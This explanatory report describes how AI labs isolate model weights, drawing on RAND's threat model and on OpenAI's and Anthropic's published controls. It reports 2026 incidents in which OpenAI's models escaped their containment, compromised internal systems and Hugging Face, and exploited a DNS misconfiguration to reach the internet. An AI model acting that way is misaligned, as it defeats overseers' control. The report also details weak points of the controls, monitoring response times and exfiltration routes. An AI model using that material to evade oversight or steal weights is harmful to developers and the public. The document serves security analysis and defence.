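# Segmented weight enclaves inside connected AI research networks

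## What a weight enclave is and what it has to stop

A weight enclave is a tightly controlled part of a computer network where an AI developer keeps its models' weights and the machines that use them, while the rest of its research network stays online. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what the model's architecture computes from a given input. They are stored as ordinary files, which total terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model.

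Developers can't lock such files away altogether, because researchers use the models all day from many machines and customers use them around the clock. An enclave is a compromise between allowing that use and preventing even one successful copy.

### Why a copied file is a lasting loss

RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, interviewed about thirty security and AI experts for a study of weight theft. It singles out the weights because they take so much to produce and a thief needs little else to use them. Reported training costs, excluding data and research, were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing at less than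 half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one.

A company can change a stolen password, but it has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights, because the copy runs on the thief's machines and nothing the developer does to the original affects it. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can also strip out the safety training that the developer added before release. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people working on the strongest grade of protection. The developer also loses its view of how people use the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that misuse is harder to monitor when people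 hold the weights than when they can reach a model only through a web page or an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's servers. In discussing takedown requests, NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. The operator of such a data center could receive a request, but there would be no outside operator to ask if the thief were a state with data centers of its own.

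Model weights have already leaked on a small scale. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, separates weights from the techniques and know-how behind them. A stolen weight file gives immediate, usable capability, while a stolen technique helps with every later model, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. An enclave does little to protect techniques, because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. It also does not stop distillation, in which an outsider trains an imitation on the model's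 answers without access to the weights.

### One lab, with and without an inner boundary

A lab's network might connect employees' laptops, a code repository, a research cluster of accelerators (the specialized chips that train and run models), and a checkpoint store. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during a training run.

In a flat network, every machine can reach every other. Suppose an employee on such a network opens a malicious attachment and an intruder takes over the laptop. The employee's login gives access to the code repository. Code from the repository runs on the cluster, and jobs on the cluster can read the checkpoint store, which holds the weights, because training requires it. The intruder has gone from a laptop to the weights in three moves, each using a permission granted for a good reason. Security people call this spread from machine to machine lateral movement.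 *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as "unhindered" once attackers are past a perimeter defense.

The lab can divide the network into segments, each with its own rules about what traffic may enter and leave. A segment is close to what NIST's glossary calls a *security domain*, an area with one security policy under one administering authority. The laptops might form one segment, and the checkpoint store and the accelerators that hold weights another. Microsegmentation applies such rules to individual machines or workloads. A training machine can then be allowed to connect to the checkpoint store while a server in the next rack that draws charts is not, and a laptop can be limited to a login gateway.

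Designers of zero trust systems assume that an attacker is already inside the network. The system therefore checks identity, device and permission at each request, and allows nothing merely because it comes from inside the building or the company network. Rose and colleagues describe the approach as protecting resources rather than network segments, but their guideline still includes both microsegmentation and an enclave-based layout among the ways to build a zero trust architecture. They expect most organizations to use a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defenses.

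Ichiriu, writing for a security vendor, gives a practical reason for the mixture. An identity check built into an application protects only that application, so an intruder on the same network can look for other open ports on the server and bypass the check. In the example, a zero trust check at the checkpoint store determines whether this account, on this device, may read this file, while microsegmentation determines whether the intruder's machine can send traffic to the store.

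That leaves the control plane, the systems that create machines, set network rules and grant permissions, as opposed to those that process data. In the lab, it would include the cloud provider's management console, the login service and the scheduler that places jobs on the cluster. An intruder who controls these systems doesn't need to break through the boundary around the checkpoint store, because he can change the rules that enforce it. If a lab builds an elaborate inner boundary but lets the ordinary company login system decide who administers it, an intruder who takes over that login system can get past the inner boundary as well as the outer one.

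### Which work needs the weights

RAND considers five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organization. In all of them, the weights must be in an accelerator's memory. Enclaves are workable only because most uses, in RAND's view, do not require flexible read access to the full weights.

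Training needs the weights most directly, since it changes them at every step. Inference, which is running the finished model to get answers, loads the weights but doesn't change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. The researcher chooses the examples and settings, and a job inside the enclave can run the training. Evaluation needs a running model, but the evaluators send questions and grade answers, so they can stay outside the enclave.

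Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, is hard to do with a weight enclave in place. Researchers want to inspect and sometimes alter the model's internal values, and RAND notes that popular interpretability and debugging software gives users full access to the weights. A lab has to either let these researchers into the enclave or rebuild their tools so that the analysis runs there and only the results leave.

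Most other work doesn't need valuable weights. Engineers write and review code, collect and clean data, plan experiments, and try out ideas on small models whose theft would matter little, while managers read charts. The laptops and the code repository in the example therefore never have to hold a checkpoint. But Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected labs to scale back.

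American defense contractors divide their networks for similar reasons. They must apply federal rules to a category of sensitive government data, and many keep that data in one bounded environment so that the rules don't extend to the whole company. Centraleyes' *CUI Enclave*, a vendor's glossary entry on the practice, gives two warnings that also apply to weights. An enclave reduces the number of systems the rules cover but does not relax the rules, and that number grows again as soon as daily practice departs from the documented plan.

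### What has to cross the boundary

An enclave would be useless for research if nothing could enter or leave it. At least six flows have to cross its boundary, and an intruder could exploit each of them.

| Flow | Direction | Why it has to cross | What an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | In | Researchers keep changing the programs that train and run models | Get altered code to run inside, with the right to read weights |
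| Data | In | Training sets, fine-tuning examples and test questions come from outside | Send input that exploits a flaw in the software that loads it |
| Administrators | In | Somebody has to repair machines and change settings | Steal a login and inherit its rights |
| Metrics | Out | Researchers follow the progress and errors of their jobs | Hide other data among the numbers and log messages |
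| Model outputs | Out | Evaluators, staff and customers read the answers | Carry data out in the answers, or train an imitation on them |
| New checkpoints | Out | Production servers, other clusters and backups need copies | Copy the weights in transit or at the destination |

Code is the hardest inward flow to secure. The programs that touch the weights need permission to read them, so an intruder who alters one of those programs gains that permission. Much of the code also comes from outside the lab. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to steal weights includes tampering with machine-learning software before it reaches the lab and exploiting flaws already in that software. Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve a sensitive change, so compromising one laptop is not enough. It does not help if both reviewers miss what the change does. Data can also carry an attack, even though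 it looks safer than code. The catalog includes prompts that cause the software around a model to execute commands.

Even small outputs can leak a model's weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight per call, which would reveal the entire model to someone who called it enough times. A function that lets an engineer choose how to score the model, and reports only the score, is open to the same abuse, and progress charts consist of such scores. Defenders can limit the leak by capping outgoing data, because a useful log is tiny compared with a weight file of several terabytes.

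A model's answers make it unclear where the boundary lies. NIST's glossary, drawing on the rules for US national security systems, defines a *logical perimeter* that extends to every intended user who receives output that no appropriate authority has reliably reviewed. By that standard, a lab that sells access to its model has a perimeter that includes all its customers. Thiergart argued that labs should treat capable models themselves as a new type of insider threat. On that view, the outputs need monitoring even when every human user is honest.

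New checkpoints are the hardest case because the data allowed to move is the weights themselves. In a list of controls, RAND recommends backing up weights regularly and storing the backups securely, so a well-run lab will make extra copies on purpose. RAND warns in a 2024 study that a less secure copy elsewhere undoes an otherwise comprehensive defense. If the lab in the example copies a checkpoint to a second enclave, the boundary includes both enclaves, but if it copies the checkpoint to a convenient folder on the research cluster, the boundary no longer protects that model.

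### Neither an air gap nor a locked folder

People often describe strong isolation as an air gap. Josefowitz (2022) reproduces the NIST definition in a mailing-list discussion, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*: the two systems have no physical connection, and people move data between them only by hand. A weight enclave does not meet this definition because it has a few live, automatic connections. TechTarget's *air gapping* also includes "logical" air gaps between systems on the same network, which administrators can create with encryption and access rules, but these do not meet the NIST definition either. So a model described as air-gapped could be in a separate room with no cables leading out, or it could be protected only by a set of permissions.

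A true air gap would give stronger protection, but customers could not use the model. RAND reserves complete network isolation for its highest security level and exempts the copies that serve production. An air gap can also be breached, since RAND's catalog of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, and people with legitimate access still enter and leave.

Ordinary access control on a storage bucket, which is a named container for files in a cloud service, is at the weaker end. The owner lists the accounts that may read the bucket, and the service refuses everyone else. But an intruder who takes over a listed account can usually read the files from anywhere and send them anywhere. If the bucket is inside an enclave, the stolen account works only from certain machines. The intruder has to reach one of those machines first, then get the copy out through exits that the lab restricts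 and monitors. RAND accordingly lists limiting access by role, segmenting the systems that process weights, and isolating the storage as separate controls. Encrypting the files gives limited protection, because the machines that run the model need them decrypted.

Chip makers also use "enclave" to mean a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read in normal operation. A weight enclave may contain such hardware, but many of the published designs concern networks, people and permissions.

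### How strong an intruder

Whether a boundary is good enough depends on who is trying to cross it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level against each, SL1 to SL5. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The resource figures, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, are rough upper bounds for one operation.

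| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
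| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state support | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND's wording is more tentative for the higher levels. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks of its class, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. Insiders share a class with criminal syndicates because the two cost about as much to defend against, although the measures differ in part. The difference is considerable for an enclave, since an insider may start inside the outer boundary with a valid badge. RAND does not require SL2 to withstand insiders, and calls them one of the biggest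 risks to a system at that level.

The scale is based on expert judgment, not measured break-in rates. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The budgets may also become outdated quickly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources, which would let a small team do what the table assigns to a larger one. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but she stressed that no lab had said so publicly.

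An organization can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that it could hold weights at SL4 while protecting research know-how only at level 2 of their parallel scale. A lab with an enclave makes a similar choice, accepting that a capable intruder may get into the laptops, the code repository and perhaps the research cluster, but relying on the checkpoint store to remain secure.

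The question is whether the inner boundary holds once the outer one has failed. By RAND's test, an independent layer of defense should stay secure even if every other layer is completely undermined. An inner boundary that shares logins, administrators or backups with the outer network may fail that test. Published designs show how developers intend to keep the enclave separate from the outer network. Intruders have reached other closely guarded secrets, including authentication seeds, password vaults, intelligence tools and signing keys, and in those cases one can trace what failed. Red teams, who attack an organization with its consent, provide something closer to a success rate.

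The publicly known cases overrepresent intruders who got caught, though. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

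## OpenAI's research clusters on Azure

OpenAI trains its models on large clusters of accelerators, which in 2024 ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, which OpenAI published on June 5, 2024, lists the controls around those clusters and the weights in them. OpenAI presented the list as a snapshot and expected the details to change, but it is specific enough to trace how a researcher gets to a checkpoint and which parts of the design an intruder would have to take over.

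OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published a month earlier, explains the reasoning behind the design. Some valuable secrets can stay offline, such as cryptocurrency in a "cold wallet" or the signing key of a root certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites. Weights are useful almost only when they are online and decrypted, so OpenAI could not protect them this way. It considered "airgap" an underspecified term for AI services. It preferred to aim for network isolation that lets AI systems work while cut off from the internet, with a carefully designed management network for administrators.

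### One request for a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to test an unreleased model, and her compute job has to read its checkpoint. OpenAI lists its controls by type, so the order of steps here is inferred from what each control does.

A researcher connects to the research network through a VPN, an encrypted link, and logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's service for accounts and logins. Entra ID assesses the risk when a session starts and when a program uses an authentication token, which stands in for the password after login. It also flags anomalous logins. A thief who tries her password from an unfamiliar computer abroad should set off these checks. They are much weaker against an intruder who already controls her laptop, because his requests come from the right device during a real session.

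After logging in, she still needs permission to read the checkpoint, which she requests through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built for this purpose. She searches for the resource, and a language model (GPT-4 in 2024) suggests a role, which is a bundle of permissions, that would give her access to it. OpenAI wanted to steer people away from broad roles that include access they don't need. People review the suggestion, and a policy for each resource determines who may approve the request. Storage that holds weights requires approval from more than one person. Her access expires after a set period unless she renews it.

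An intruder who takes over the account of someone who never works with weights gains no direct access to the weight store. The intruder would have to file a request that other people read, as would an employee acting alone. Expiring grants address a more ordinary problem, researchers who keep access after changing projects. Neither measure stops an intruder who takes over an account while its grant is active. OpenAI has not said how long grants last or how many people hold one on a given day, and those two numbers largely determine how many accounts are worth stealing.

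With her grant, the researcher submits the job to Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs across a cluster. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. Role-based access control determines whether her account may start jobs in that part of the cluster. An admission controller then checks the job itself and can reject it if it requests more privileges or network access than the baseline allows. Without this second check, someone with ordinary permission to run jobs might start one with administrator rights on the host machine and use them to read other jobs' memory.

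Containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, a container runtime that handles most of a program's operating system requests itself instead of passing them to that core. OpenAI did not say which tasks counted as higher-risk, and routine checkpoint tests may not have been among them.

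To fetch the weight file, the job needs credentials, which OpenAI keeps in key management services that release them only to authorized users and workloads. The weight storage connects to the research environment by private link, an Azure feature that gives a storage account an address inside the customer's network. Azure also authenticates and authorizes each access. A thief who stole only the storage credential and tried it from home would have a valid identity but would be outside that network. OpenAI claims only that private links reduce exposure to the internet, so it is unclear whether another route to the storage existed.

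A finished job's results have to leave the research environment, which blocks outbound traffic by default and allows it only to listed internet destinations. Private links help shorten this list, since services that a job can reach privately don't need to be on it. If malicious code hidden in the researcher's job tries to send the checkpoint to an unknown server, the network refuses the connection. But the rule restricts only where data goes, so the checkpoint could still leave through an approved site where outsiders can also collect files. OpenAI's list doesn't limit the volume of data sent, a control that Anthropic has added to its own systems.

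OpenAI backs up all of this with what it calls a "mosaic" of detection methods, which it keeps secret.

### What reaches across the boundary

The layers of this design are not fully independent by RAND's test, because several components each support so many of the checks that losing one would weaken several layers at once.

Entra ID is the first of them. The researcher logs in with it, and Azure checks an identity again when her job opens the storage account. An intruder with administrator rights over the identity system could take over or create an account that looks legitimate at both points. Whether the research clusters share this system with the company's email and office software matters a great deal, but OpenAI says only that Entra ID integrates with its internal authentication and authorization frameworks. Microsoft operates both Entra ID and the storage, so it has power over the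 whole tenancy. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that unauthorized cloud engineers, and intruders abusing their credentials, must not be able to reach weights, but it listed this protection among measures that still needed research and investment.

The Kubernetes control plane is just as exposed. Its administrator decides which jobs start, which identities they run under and which admission rules apply. Labs commonly set network policies in Kubernetes too, in which case the same administrator can loosen the outbound rules. A separate firewall outside the cluster would enforce the egress list independently, but OpenAI has not said whether it has one.

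The build pipeline is the least obvious route for an intruder. OpenAI defines its infrastructure in code, and an automated system builds it, tests it and restores the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. An intruder who opens a connection by hand may find it closed again within hours, but if he gets his change into the code, the pipeline will apply it. OpenAI restricts who may create or start these pipelines and who can reach the machines that run them, and it requires more than one approval before code enters the deployment branch. The network rules around the weights therefore depend on reviewers catching harmful code changes. AccessManager has a similar weakness, since anyone able to edit its policies could choose who approves access.

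OpenAI also permits exceptions, arguing that research needs rapid changes to infrastructure and that exceptions are sometimes vital, provided other controls compensate for them. This is sensible up to a point, because researchers who can't work inside a boundary will find ways around it. But OpenAI does not say how many exceptions there are, who grants them or whether they expire. Its list of protections for weights begins with "may include", so the published design is best read as describing the normal case.

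An outsider can't judge the secret detection methods either. Keeping them secret is ordinary practice, since a description would help an intruder avoid them, but it also hides how long an intruder could work unnoticed. By June 2024 a security consultancy had tested the research environment, and an internal red team was assessing it. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company has since hired SpecterOps, a firm that simulates attacks, to continuously test its corporate, cloud and production environments. It also raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. These announcements show that testing takes place but don't include the results.

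### 2025: compartments and offline systems

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the changes as stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model in January allegedly trained on ChatGPT data. Training on ChatGPT data would be distillation, which needs no access to the weights, so the new controls would not have prevented it.

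According to Futurism's account of the report, one measure, called "information tenting", limited how many OpenAI employees could see sensitive information, such as algorithms and new products, or enter the spaces where colleagues discussed it. Tenting mainly protects techniques rather than weights. In a policy document that February, OpenAI (2025) had already listed "high value algorithmic secrets" and its training environments as things to safeguard.

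Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI isolated proprietary technology in offline computer systems, introduced fingerprint scans for some office areas, strengthened physical security at its data centers and hired more security staff. It also reports a deny-by-default internet policy, under which every external connection needs explicit approval. OpenAI had described this rule for its research environment a year earlier. The press may have picked up the existing policy, or OpenAI may have extended it to the rest of the company, as Futurism's version suggests. It is also unclear what OpenAI moved offline. A checkpoint on a machine with no network connection is of little use for training on a large cluster, so offline systems are more plausible for documents, code and archived copies than for weights in daily use.

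The description of OpenAI's Azure setup is also out of date. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that protects model weights "across multiple cloud environments". Each cloud has its own storage and login services, so OpenAI has to rebuild the equivalent of a private link or an Entra ID check in each. A model with copies in all of them would be only as secure as the weakest cloud. For Stargate, its data-center program, OpenAI promised zero trust architecture and hardware-backed security. In a statement on partnerships with other countries, OpenAI said that nobody would gain access to its models without its direct approval.

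### 2026: containing the models

The 2024 design guards against people who want the weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident prompted most of the changes that followed.

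Much of the security that protects a model's weights also helps contain the model. A default-deny rule, for example, blocks both the removal of a stolen checkpoint and a running model's attempts to reach an outside server. In early August, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for such a model during development, regardless of release plans.

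OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its new measures, without further detail. The much longer *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), also from OpenAI, contains nothing specific on weight storage. It concerns the programs that run in the clusters, and its requirements for them go well beyond the 2024 design. OpenAI had used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks. It now requires stronger sandboxes for every workload that executes model-written or other untrusted code, and for software that could be compromised by processing a model's output.

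OpenAI also changed its network rules. It says it designed the new controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. This is close to RAND's idea of an independent layer, though it is a statement of design, not a test result. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that don't expire. So the expiring grants that OpenAI described for sensitive resources in 2024 had not replaced permanent ones everywhere.

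OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work several times in 2026 to put such measures in place. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the July incident | Frontier models running in research clusters, where the runs could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored a limited path for code execution, then reviewed the workloads one by one |
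| From August 7 | Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls | OpenAI moved workloads to stricter environments, safety and alignment work first |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | RL training on the latest models intended for release | OpenAI hardened and attacked its own research environments and widened its monitoring |
| Still on hold on August 18 | The largest planned frontier RL run | OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards |
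| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI searched for and repaired weaknesses in its containment |

The last stop followed a second failure on September 20, when a model in training exploited a single misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. By then OpenAI had replaced the live internet in frontier training with an offline copy of parts of the web, in which models learn to browse and use applications.

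OpenAI then set groups of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, to look for ways out. In an October 23 statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI reported no route to the internet that the agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a difficult or visible route. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a workload from the hardware), and hidden hardware channels through which agents could communicate. OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defenses. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Reuters in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

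Monitoring has the highest overhead of the measures with published figures. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise are expected to pause the activity. According to ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a "Control Room" system can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of the order.

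Those response times are better suited to stopping a model that misbehaves over hours than to stopping a theft of weights. The alert and the decision could together take an hour, and a single 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 4.5 terabytes in that time, as much as the weight files of some very large models. Preventing theft therefore still depends on the storage permissions and the egress rules.

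OpenAI lost time as well as computing to the pauses. In August it reported great cost and delay to frontier research, and at the end of November it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays two earlier explanations of why labs had not disconnected from the internet. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, which draw on many resources and tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted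 that one company acting alone would gain enough security to justify the burden. The step that OpenAI announced in October, and had largely taken before the September failure, is narrower. It removed live internet access from models in frontier training, which does not require researchers to move.

This isolation ends after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. In research, frontier models train without live internet, inside restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. ITHome reports that in internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. So a model that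 spent months behind a hard boundary may later work with the code repositories and services that boundary depends on. Whether it could change them would depend on the approvals and permissions described in 2024, and on how much of the review people delegate to models.

### The 2023 intrusion and who could check it

A hacker breached OpenAI's internal network before any of these designs became public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed its technology. According to two people familiar with the incident, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers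 or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

If this account is right, the hacker obtained some of the knowledge behind the weights but not the weights themselves. The account is weak evidence that an inner boundary held, because the hacker may never have tried to go further and OpenAI has not published how it separated the forum from the research clusters at the time. The assurance also evidently came from inside the company, which had an interest in the incident being seen as limited.

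The best evidence would be OpenAI's login, network and storage records from early 2023, if it recorded enough and kept them. Microsoft could compare them with its own records for whatever ran on Azure, though it was a major investor in OpenAI and so not independent. The FBI could have investigated independently if OpenAI had called it in. Penetration testers can find out whether a boundary would stop them today, but not what an earlier intruder reached. The absence of leaked OpenAI weights online is weak evidence that none were stolen, because a capable thief would have good reason to keep them private.

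Outside scrutiny has grown since then, mostly of how models behave. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Their first assignments cover alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models in training, but not an audit of the weight store or a review of the 2023 intrusion. The agreements also give more people legitimate access to checkpoints, and OpenAI must secure their accounts and devices too. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. A court can compel a company to produce internal records, but this case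 concerns the conduct of OpenAI's models, so records of the 2023 intrusion may fall outside it.

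## Anthropic's limits on data leaving its weight-holding systems

OpenAI's published design restricts where data from its research network may go, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has added a limit on how fast data may leave. Because weight files are so large, this limit should hinder a thief far more than anyone else.

The restriction dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches a model's protections to the harm the model could do, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*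 (2025) describes filters that block dangerous answers and security measures that protect the weights, which would run without the filters if stolen.

### Which attackers the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." ASL-3 is on a different scale from RAND's SL3 and has its own list of attackers.

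| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains from unknown software flaws |
| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a new attack chain or a compromised insider |
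| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process weights | Anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |

Anthropic left out the strongest groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That reasoning fits the weapons threat behind ASL-3. A state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a chatbot's help with biology, but it might still want the weights so that it could catch up in AI or run cyberattacks, and the standard does not commit Anthropic to stopping it.

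The exclusion of insiders covers everyone who may ask for access as well as those who have it. Anthropic made this exclusion explicit in a revision on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the standard. The attackers in scope are close to RAND's OC3 class, except that OC3 includes insiders with real access. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it listed better mitigations against sophisticated insiders among its next tasks.

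Anthropic has since loosened the form of the standard. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. In a Risk Report that month, Anthropic said it had found the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". It kept ASL-3 as the name of a stronger tier of protection, with the same aim and much the same exclusions.

### From a laptop to the weights

Anthropic considered six routes of attack: employees' devices, the supply chain, physical intrusion, cloud services, the widening of limited permissions, and the removal of data. It says it added more than 100 controls against them but describes only a handful in detail.

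Anthropic's laptops run only software the company has approved in advance, a control called binary allowlisting. If an intruder persuades an employee to open a malicious attachment, an unknown program in it should not start. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with software that watches the device for suspicious behavior, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled intruder could misuse a program already on the list or steal a login with a fake web page. Anthropic counters fake pages with hardware keys that work only with the genuine site.

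An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This is close to OpenAI's arrangement and equally exposed to an intruder who takes over an account while its approval is active. The February 2026 Risk Report describes several controls that reduce this risk. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Systems with weights accept logins only from approved devices that Anthropic manages, and sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network location, so a stolen login token should be useless on the thief's own machine. Cloud policies also prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter, even if they are only copying a checkpoint there for convenience.

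The other way to reach the weights is through code that has permission to read them. For its most sensitive repositories, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, assigns critical parts to named teams, and accepts only signed commits, which are code changes with a cryptographic signature. A signature ties a change to someone's key, so it offers no protection if an intruder controls the laptop where the engineer signs. Reviewers then have to spot the harmful change. To avoid slowing engineers down, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files.

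Both documents mention segmentation only briefly. In February 2026 Anthropic described it as isolating environments of different sensitivity from each other to limit lateral movement. This is less than OpenAI published, and outsiders cannot tell how many segments there are or which login and administration systems they share. In 2025 Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some already existed. Outside auditors had examined an early version of the design and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not list.

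### How long a capped theft takes

Anthropic called its egress bandwidth caps "preliminary" and the most experimental of the new measures. They limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Setting them up also required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly remove the weights unnoticed, "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise." A cap that strong would be an independent layer by RAND's test. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the caps made a large theft more time-consuming and easier to detect.

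The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which it leaves. Anthropic has published neither its model sizes nor its caps, so the figures here are illustrative. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to leave. The last column assumes that the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which reduces the model's quality somewhat.

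| Cap | 2-terabyte file | Same file shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
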